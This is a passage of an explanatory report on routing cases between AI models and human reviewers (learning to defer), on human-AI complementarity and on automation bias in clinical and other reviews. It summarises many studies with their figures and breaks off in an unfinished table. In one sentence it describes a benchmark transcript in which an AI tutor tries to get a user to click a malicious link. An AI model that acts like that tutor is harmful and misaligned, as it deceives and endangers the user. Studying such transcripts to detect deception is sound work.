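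After training, the system sends a case to the reviewer when the output for "defer" is at least as large as the output for every class. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal solution to this training problem gives the best possible rule. If the reviewer's accuracy on a case is a, the ideal share of class k is P(y = k | x) / (1 + a) and the ideal share of "defer" is a / (1 + a). For a garbled report, the top class gets 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.40 and "defer" gets 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, so the model classifies it. For a factory report, the top class gets 0.46 and "defer" gets 0.49, so the report goes to a reviewer.

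Developers can also multiply −log q_y by a weight α for cases the reviewer got right. A low weight focuses training on the cases reviewers get wrong. In simulations with simple linear models, α = 0 gave accuracy 6.4 points higher than separate training, while α = 1 matched separate training.

Mozannar and Sontag also tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using labels from real crowdworkers. A typical crowdworker was right on 95.2% of the photographs. The system reached 96.3% with joint training and 95.1% with separate estimates, so separate estimates did no better than leaving every photograph to people. But joint training needed more than twice as many reviews, sending 48% of the photographs to people, compared with 21% for separate estimates.

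Minimising total errors does not ensure that they are spread evenly across groups. In a test on detecting abusive tweets, the classifier's false positive rate was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated reviewer, the difference was 0.03. When the system chose between the classifier and the reviewer by comparing their confidence, the difference rose to 0.449. Joint training did not reduce this difference significantly.

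### What the method needs to know about reviewers

Learning to defer requires past cases with both a known right answer and a reviewer's answer. An organisation that already routes by confidence has reviewers' answers mainly for uncertain cases, so it can learn little from its records about whether reviewers would do better on confident ones such as the factory reports. Random audits like those Deng proposes for payments would supply reviewers' answers for confident cases. Only some of the cases need human answers. In the CIFAR-10 test, Mozannar and Sontag had them for only 5,000 photographs, trained a model on these to predict where people would go wrong, and used its predictions for another 50,000. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with systems that learn while in use, from feedback that arrives late and only for the cases people decide.

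The extra-class method can also give poorly calibrated estimates of the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer's accuracy is a, the ideal share for "defer" is a / (1 + a), so developers can estimate accuracy from the model's actual share, q_defer, as q_defer / (1 − q_defer). But nothing in training keeps q_defer from exceeding 0.5, and a share of 0.6 would give an estimated accuracy of 150%. The system might still route that case correctly, but a manager could not use the estimate to decide whether the review was worth its cost.

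*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) estimates error rates directly, which keeps them between 0 and 1. Its method chooses both an expert and the extra information to give that expert, such as a retrieved document. It estimates how often each combination fails, separately for cases that a fixed reference expert gets right and wrong. Suppose a reviewer with the patient's history is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference expert gets right and 60% of those the reference expert gets wrong. If the reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases, the reviewer's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The records must include the answer every expert gives without extra information, but they don't have to include every source of extra information. Those answers are expensive to collect from people, though cheap to collect from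 software.

Reviewers' accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rule trained on their average accuracy would send them the same cases at both times. In the paper's method, the "defer" output instead depends on the sequence of cases so far and on whether the reviewer's recent answers were right.

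Mou and colleagues tested this on sequences of 50 photographs, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Accuracy rose from 90.4% with ordinary learning to defer to 93.7% for one annotator, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the annotator with the smallest gain. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, but they had only 200 answers per annotator, and the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

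Most of the improvement came from learning how each annotator's accuracy usually changed over time. Withholding all feedback about their answers from the system made results at most 0.36 points worse. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern, but a system gets feedback only on cases it sends to the reviewer. If it stops sending cases to someone who is tired, it cannot tell when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check.

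A new reviewer has no track record. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups past annotators by their typical mistakes, such as labelling horses as deer and trucks as cars. A new person labels a small set of cases with known answers, and the software matches that person to a group. The method then merges the person's answer with the model's on every case, so it does not reduce the number of reviews. However, a routing system could use the same kind of short test.

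With several reviewers, the system can also learn which reviewer is best at which cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this on noisy photographs with three simulated reviewers, each of whom knew different classes. The reviewers its method chose were right substantially more often than those chosen by a rule that picked a reviewer at random whenever the model's confidence was below 0.5.

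### The most that routing can gain

Complementarity means that person and model together are more accurate than either alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much of it routing could achieve. Let Ω be the share of cases where the person is right and the model is wrong, and R the share where the model is right and the person is wrong. Perfect routing would pick a right answer whenever there was one, so it would beat the model by Ω and the person by R. Routing can therefore beat the better of the two by at most the smaller of Ω and R.

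If a reviewer is right on 80% of cases and the model on 85%, the possible gain from routing depends on how much their errors overlap. If the reviewer is wrong on every case the model gets wrong, Ω is zero and routing cannot help. If the reviewer and the model are never wrong on the same case, Ω is 15% and perfect routing would get every case right. Real routing does worse because nobody knows in advance which cases belong to Ω. It beats the model only if it sends the reviewer more cases from Ω than from R.

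### A test on 1,886 questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether confidence scores can find those cases in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science questions, fact searches, long stories, reasoning puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's. More than 420 people recruited online also answered questions, with three to five people on each. They could search the web and consult other AI tools, but could not rely on AI alone.

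Xu and colleagues left one set of 300 factual questions out of the routing test because the AI got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate the AI's and the people's confidence and to choose thresholds. On the 952 questions kept for testing, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9%.

The best routing rules reached 69.3% accuracy, 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone. That is four more right answers out of 952, three of them in the fact searches. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the result is compatible with no gain.

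People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The two overall accuracies imply that the AI was right and people were wrong on about 28%. So for every question where people could correct the AI, there were about three where they would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The AI's confidence was too weak a signal to tell these two kinds of question apart. On the deception transcripts, its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance.

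### Help with the least certain questions

Xu and colleagues then studied the questions on which the AI was least confident, usually the lowest 10% from each source. This gave 191 questions, of which they used 122 for testing. Low confidence did mark likely errors, since the AI was right on only 37.7% of them. But individuals working without help were right on only 28.4%, and majority votes on 35.2%, so sending all these questions to people would have lowered accuracy. A rule that also used people's confidence reached 41.8%, but for majority votes the improvement was not statistically significant.

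New groups of participants tried two forms of assistance on the same questions. In top-2 assistance, they saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In subtask delegation, the AI split each question into an average of about nine subquestions and proposed an answer to each. A person had to answer the subquestions on which the AI's confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the AI then combined all the answers into a final one. The table shows how many questions each method got right by majority vote.

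| Type of question | Number | People alone | Top-2 assistance | Subtask delegation | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact searches | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception transcripts | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
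| Total | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Showing people the AI's top two answers raised the accuracy of individual answers from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. By majority vote, people answered only one more question correctly than the AI. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. Individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong. The suggestions helped people find the relevant part of a long story, but did harm when checking them was tedious. Some people also stuck with the AI's first suggestion when its second was correct.

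Subtask delegation did worse overall than people working without help. It suited fact searches, where a person could look up each missing fact separately. Results also improved on the long stories, but the AI answered nearly all the subtasks itself, so human answers contributed little to the improvement. Delegation failed on science questions that required people to consider several technical constraints at once. Sometimes the AI was confident about every step, asked people nothing, and reached a wrong answer.

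It also got every deception transcript wrong, because the AI divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The subtasks covered weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none involved checking whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious.

The participants were not specialists, and experts might have done much better on the science questions. The gap in accuracy between people and AI was also large, which leaves little room for the two to do better together than either would alone. Shi and colleagues ran a follow-up with 3,957 questions and 416 people, in which the two were closer in accuracy. The majority answer from unassisted people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet. People were right and Sonnet was wrong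 on 12.7% of questions, so always choosing the right one of the two would have reached 78.0% accuracy.

Shi and colleagues found that actual routing did not improve accuracy on average across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, calibration method, and pairing of people with AI. Even when they used the test results to choose the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better of the person and the AI. This suggests that a larger pool of useful human answers is not enough without a better way to find them.

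The follow-up also tested versions of both forms of assistance, and both made people worse at correcting the AI. On questions Sonnet got wrong, the majority answer was right 36.7% of the time without assistance, but only 20.6% of the time when people saw Sonnet's top three answers. Subtask delegation with Google's Gemini lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions Gemini got wrong. An organisation that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy would have missed this drop, because overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%.

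### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

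People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. The AI was also 73% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, but people alone were right 55% of the time, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

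These averages are weak evidence about routing, because in more than 95% of the systems the AI gave advice and a person made every decision. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but not statistically significant.

The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, with small checks by the researchers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Studies that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both measures. This is encouraging for routing, but those studies may have differed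 in other ways, and dividing a task into parts differs from dividing a set of cases, as routing does.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out formal conditions for a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone. If their shared answer becomes final whenever they agree, the combination beats the AI only if the person overrules it rightly more often than wrongly, and beats the person only if the AI's advice corrects their mistakes more often than it turns their right answers into wrong ones. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which people correct the AI less because it is much better than they are. This is consistent with the losses Vaccaro and colleagues found where the AI alone outperformed the person alone.

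### When reviewers improve on the model

Whether reviewers do better than the model depends on how accurate each is on the cases sent for review, under the reviewers' actual working conditions. Overall accuracy cannot settle this. Xu and colleagues' participants were worse than the AI both overall and on the questions where it was least certain. In Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the AI was better than most radiologists overall but worse than them where it was uncertain. Reviewers are most likely to do better on the cases they receive when they have information the model doesn't, as the child-welfare staff did.

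An organisation can test whether its reviewers do better than the model by having them decide a random sample of routed cases without seeing the model's answer, and then establishing the right answers independently. Suppose that, of 300 cases, only the reviewer is right on 60 and only the model is right on 40. Review then adds a net 20 right answers, which raises accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. If the two were equally accurate, chance would typically produce a difference of about 10 in either direction, so 20 is only just large enough to be convincing. The sample should also include some cases the model would have decided automatically, because otherwise the organisation would never find its equivalent of the factory reports.

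## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

The worked example assumes that reviewers judge routed cases for themselves and get 75% of them right. In practice, many reviewers see the model's answer while they work and sometimes over-rely on it. Over-reliance means accepting model output that is wrong when the reviewer could have known better. For example, a bank analyst over-relies on software if they clear a payment because the software rated it legitimate, even though the customer's file shows that the card was stolen. If the theft was not yet on file and nothing else looked odd, clearing the payment would be a mistake but not over-reliance.

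Automation bias is a tendency that can lead to over-reliance. An analyst who stops opening customers' files and copies the software's answers shows automation bias even when the software makes no mistakes. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, distinguish commission errors, in which people adopt wrong output, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

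Complacency is failing to keep watching a system that usually works, as when staff stop spot-checking automatic decisions. In a routing system, it is mainly a risk for cases decided automatically, because the system has already flagged the cases sent to reviewers.

Anchoring is the pull of a number that someone has seen on their own later estimate. It can affect a reviewer who looks carefully. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

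weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40%, they have moved halfway to the AI's estimate, and the weight is 0.5. That may be sensible, because the best guess is halfway between two estimates that are independent and equally good. A weight above zero therefore does not by itself show over-reliance.

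Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which a reviewer rejects right output despite having good reason to accept it.

### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

Someone who follows a usually accurate model will sometimes be wrong, and may still have made the best choice available. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, and a reviewer who is right 75% of the time disagrees with a model that is right 93.7% of the time, its overall accuracy in the worked example. If their errors are independent, the chance that the model is the one that is right is

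(0.937 × 0.25) / (0.937 × 0.25 + 0.063 × 0.75) = 0.83.

The reviewer should accept the model's answer, even though it will be wrong about one time in six. These errors are expected under a good policy and are not over-reliance.

The model is right on only 55% of routed cases. Using 0.55 instead of 0.937 lowers the chance that the model is right in a disagreement to 29%, so the reviewer should keep their own answer. A reviewer who learned to trust the model from its overall record would therefore trust it too much on routed cases. Whether they could have known better depends partly on whether the organisation told them how accurate the model is on those cases.

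A reviewer who never looked at the evidence cannot use this defence, because they had no judgement of their own to weigh against the model's prediction.

### Three ways to measure it

Suppose reviewers copy the model on 40% of the 1,000 routed cases, chosen at random, and judge the rest independently. Their accuracy is then

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.67.

Reviewers who copy the model's answer in a random 40% of 1,000 cases get 670 right instead of 750, and the gain from review falls from 200 cases to 120. The organisation still pays for 1,000 reviews. When copying is random, the gain falls in proportion to the share of cases copied. Reviewers who copied only the cases they found hardest might lose less.

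Researchers would see this copying differently depending on what they measured. The table assumes yes-or-no questions and independent errors.

| Measure | Result with 40% copying | Result with no copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the model's 450 errors that reviewers agree with | 55% | 25% |
| Right judgements replaced by the model's wrong answer | 135 | 0 |
| Reviewers' accuracy | 67% | 75% |

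Agreement with wrong advice is the easiest sign of over-reliance to measure, but it includes errors that reviewers would have made on their own. These make up a quarter of the model's errors, so the 55% agreement rate overstates the model's influence.

Counting how often people change a right judgement to a wrong one avoids this problem, but it requires recording the reviewer's judgement before they see the model's prediction. A reviewer who copies the model without looking at the case never forms a judgement of their own. Asking for one makes the reviewer look, which may prevent the copying that the researchers wanted to measure.

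Comparing accuracy with an unassisted baseline shows the net effect. In the example, copying the model replaces 135 right judgements with wrong answers and 55 wrong judgements with right ones, but the comparison shows only the net loss of 80. It also cannot show why accuracy fell, since a distracting screen could have the same effect as misplaced trust.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a doctor might reject a prediction but order a scan because of it, and none of these measures would count that as a benefit.

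### Right advice compared with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy with a right suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
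| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, resisted wrong AI suggestions better than their colleagues did. They still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

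These gaps of 37 to 60 points come from comparing wrong advice with right advice, so they don't measure how much harm wrong advice does compared with no advice. Some radiologists would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms without any advice. The first ten suggestions were all right, which may also have led radiologists to trust the later ones too much. The error rate of 12 in 40 (30%) is lower than the 45% among the routed cases in the worked example.

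*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of language-model advice with the same gap in its design. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

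Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The training therefore did not stop physicians from using faulty advice, but the trial could not test whether it helped, because every participant had received it.

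The trial had no control group without access to AI advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 75%, the difference between the groups would come almost entirely from error-free advice helping, with faulty advice doing little harm overall, whereas if they would have scored 85%, nearly all of the difference would come from faulty advice doing harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews both experiments and concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or studies limited by their design, which cannot establish how large or lasting the harm is.

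### Pathologists who changed their answers

Rosbach and colleagues first asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate, without advice, the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the specialists estimated the same images again with predictions from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half the images. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

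Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, a specialist switched to the AI's side of 25%. These switches corrected 29 wrong estimates and made 38 right ones wrong. Those 38 are about 7% of the 560, which is the rate of automation bias they report.

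The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where wrong advice could not have spoiled a right answer because the AI was on the correct side of the line or the specialist's first answer was already wrong. The rate among the cases at risk must therefore be higher. But people's estimates vary from day to day, so someone who estimates 27% one day and 24% two weeks later may have crossed the line without any influence from the AI. No group repeated the task without AI, so we cannot tell how many of the 38 changes would have happened anyway.

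The AI still reduced the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. People can therefore over-rely on the AI in some cases and still benefit from it overall.

The countdown did not make spoiled answers more common, with 19 in each condition. Their average error was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the difference could be due to chance, because there were few cases and the errors varied widely.

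There is better evidence that specialists gave the AI more weight when rushed. A reliance score running from 0 to 1 rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54. The score ignores whether people move toward the advice or away from it, so a person who lowers their estimate from 40% to 30% after seeing advice of 60% still scores 0.25. A regression that accounts for direction gave a similar result, with the weight on the AI's prediction rising from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

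### Comparisons with unassisted readers

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Because the same readers saw the same scans both ways, this comparison comes closer to measuring harm than the one in the mammogram experiment, though 30 readings per group is a small sample.

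Estimates of over-reliance also depend on the choice of baseline. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, pathologists classified the hardest liver cancer images with 76% accuracy when unaided, 95% when the model's prediction was right and 31% when it was wrong. For easier images, the figures were 92%, 98% and 65%. This suggests that wrong predictions do more harm on hard cases, the kind that routing sends to people. But the 76% baseline includes hard images that the model got right. If the images it got wrong were also harder for people, its wrong predictions lowered accuracy by less than the 45-point difference between 76% and 31%.

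*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares readers' answers on X-rays before and after they saw AI feedback. Students gained 13.0 points when the AI was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong. At those averages, an AI that was right more than about 42% of the time would help them overall. Whether advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it is right, how well people can tell whether it is right, and how far wrong advice misleads them.

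### Learning from contrary outcomes

Reviewers might come to distrust a faulty model as they see its results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with physicians recruited online. In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the rest as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. In both groups of patients, 70% of those treated and 20% of those untreated recovered, so the classification was no help in deciding whom to treat.

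The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51.0 for the others.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The average ratings were 67.6 for patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 47.2 for the others. The physicians did not notice that the labels were wrong or that the drug had no effect.

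One explanation is that the labels influenced which patients physicians treated, and so which outcomes they saw. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others. At a 70% recovery rate, about 19 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 12 of the others would recover. The rates are the same, but someone keeping only a rough count would remember more successes in the "highly sensitive" group. Similarly, a bank that blocks every payment its model rates as fraud may never learn which ones were legitimate.

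Following the labels was reasonable for the first few patients, since the physicians had no other information and Vinas and colleagues had not told them whether the AI had been validated. It became harder to justify as the outcomes accumulated. Physicians treating real patients would also have medical histories and prior knowledge of the drug, so they might notice a problem with the labels sooner. The experiments had no group with labels from a human colleague, so it is unclear whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI.

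### Whether the source matters

Wrong information may mislead people no matter where it comes from. If so, experiments with faulty AI advice show a weakness in how people use advice in general, and the term "automation bias" is misleading.

The best test is to change only the stated source of the advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, did this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI and half as coming from an experienced radiologist.

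Inaccurate advice sharply lowered accuracy in both groups, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labeled as AI, but they did not follow it significantly less. People's stated opinions of AI can therefore be a poor indicator of how much they rely on it. Vinas and colleagues similarly found in their first experiment that physicians' opinions of the AI did not predict how they treated patients.

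Gaube and colleagues also describe 28% of the radiologists as "susceptible" because they were wrong both times the advice was inaccurate, while another 28% were right both times. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being wrong on each of those two cases, about 25% would be wrong on both and 25% right on both. The results are therefore weak evidence that some radiologists are consistently gullible and others consistently sceptical.

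The stated source of a judgement can matter in other settings. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. A label attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI.

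When the fair mark was 8, teachers' own marks differed from it by an average of 1.4 points with the colleague label and 1.6 with the AI label. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the colleague label. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no significant difference. Teachers were more willing to leave an unfairly harsh mark in place if they thought it came from an AI.

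Most of the effect in these two experiments did not depend on the stated source. Teachers left much of the error in place under either label, and physicians followed bad advice from both supposed sources. But the grading experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that the source never matters. For an organisation that uses routing, the harm is the same either way, because a reviewer who sees the model's wrong answer is less likely to give the right one.

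### Rejecting right answers

If reviewers reversed every answer the model gave to yes-or-no questions, they would never accept a wrong one, but they would be right on only 45% of the routed cases in the worked example. An organisation therefore also has to measure how often reviewers reject correct output. Even in the mammogram experiment, the radiologists chose a different category from the AI's in about a fifth of the cases where the AI was right.

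In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge written cases of possible urinary tract infection twice. Between the two judgments, some saw an AI prediction and others saw the result of an equally accurate dipstick test, a common urine test. The physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick test, and about a third largely ignored the AI. When those who used the AI prediction also saw a second result that added no information, they wrongly treated the two as separate evidence, much as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues double-counted what the AI had detected in the X-ray.

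Under-reliance can also waste a model's large advantage over its users. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%.

Whether accepting wrong suggestions or rejecting right ones leads to more errors depends on how often the model is right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a right suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis. The other results imply that both the examiner and the AI were wrong in only about 10% of cases. But the AI was right about 85% of the time, so examiners made errors in about 19% of the cases where it was right and 64% of the cases where it was wrong. If those two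 rates held for a model that was right on 55% of the cases sent to reviewers, both the reviewer and the model would be wrong in about 29% of those cases, and reviewers would reject a right suggestion and make an error in about 10%.

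## What to tell the reviewer about a routed case

An organisation that sends a case to a reviewer also has to decide how much the reviewer learns about the model's attempt. Take the injury report about the falling box, and suppose the model gives a slip a probability of 0.48 and overexertion a probability of 0.44. The reviewer's screen could show:

- the report alone
- the report and a note that the model deferred, meaning that it left the decision to a person
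- the model's prediction, "slip"
- the prediction and its confidence score, 48%
- a short list of possible answers, "slip or overexertion".

Researchers often estimate a routing system's accuracy without testing any of these screens. They collect people's answers and the model's answers separately, then calculate how many would have been right if each case had gone to one or the other. Like the worked example, this method assumes that people answer deferred cases as they would if there were no model.

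### Animals in camera-trap images

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About 70% of these photographs are empty, because wind or heat can set off the camera. A set of models estimated the probability that each image contained an animal, and the system deferred images with mid-range probabilities to people. These were about 1% of the total, which would leave people about 1,000 images to check each month instead of 109,000. The models were right on 57.7% of the deferred images and 97.8% of the rest.

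In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 deferred images, 20 with each of four messages. Bondi and colleagues chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half of them. The two approximate figures in the table follow from the averages they report.

| | No mention of deferral | "AI model deferred" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No prediction | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

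The note about deferral raised accuracy by 3.5 points, although it contained no information about what was in the image. Bondi and colleagues think participants took the note as a sign that the image was difficult, and so concentrated harder. The team could not check this because it did not record how long participants spent on each image.

The note may have been more effective in the experiment than it would be at work, because participants saw it on only half of the images and did not know that the model had deferred all 80. It therefore singled out some images for extra care. In a review queue, every case would carry the same note, and reviewers might stop noticing it. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about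 the delegation.

### Why the predictions did harm

Showing the prediction without mentioning deferral raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images the model got wrong. On the images the model got wrong, participants were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with about half the time with the other three messages. One of those three also gave the prediction but said the model had deferred, so mentioning deferral seems to have protected participants from the worst of the effect.

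The main reason for the imbalance is that people also struggled with the images the model got wrong. Without any message, participants agreed with the model on 69.6% of the images it got right, so a correct prediction could improve at most the other 30.4% of their answers. They agreed with it on only 44.9% of the images it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could harm up to 55.1%. The 5.1-point gain is about 17% of the answers that could improve, and the 8.7-point loss is about 16% of those that could get worse. Participants therefore seem to have followed right and wrong predictions about equally readily, but wrong predictions could change a larger share of answers.

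This gives a simple estimate of what showing a prediction will do. Suppose that a share s of the people who would have disagreed with the model adopt its answer, whether or not it is right. Accuracy rises on cases where only the model would have been right and falls on cases where only the person would have been. The difference between those two groups of cases is the difference in accuracy, so

change in accuracy = s × (model's accuracy − reviewer's accuracy),

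with both accuracies measured on the cases where the reviewer sees the prediction. In the worked example, the model is right on 55% of routed cases and an independent reviewer on 75%. If s is one sixth, showing the prediction lowers the reviewer's accuracy by about 3.3 points, or 33 of the 1,000 routed cases.

The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which made the model look slightly worse than it would be in use. At the rates above, showing reviewers the predictions would raise accuracy only if the model were right on more than about 63% of deferred images, and it was actually right on 57.7%.

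People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure. Seeing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 11.6 points on images where participants had low confidence in their own answers, and by 4.5 points where they had high confidence. Participants had practised on ten images with the model's help, and the model was right on nine, so they may have expected it to be more reliable than it was on the deferred images.

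Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern in every task. They gave the survey to two people who work with the Serengeti images professionally. The deferral note helped both, but the four messages affected them somewhat differently than they affected the main group.

### Clinicians and withheld predictions

The deferral note did harm in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing, using details from 45 real hospital cases. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these causes, or none.

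Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, a model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each cause. Three of these six patients had at least one score that was likely to mislead. A randomly chosen 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of each score that was likely to mislead, but still saw the model's other scores for the same patient. The table covers only decisions where the model's score was likely to mislead.

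| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
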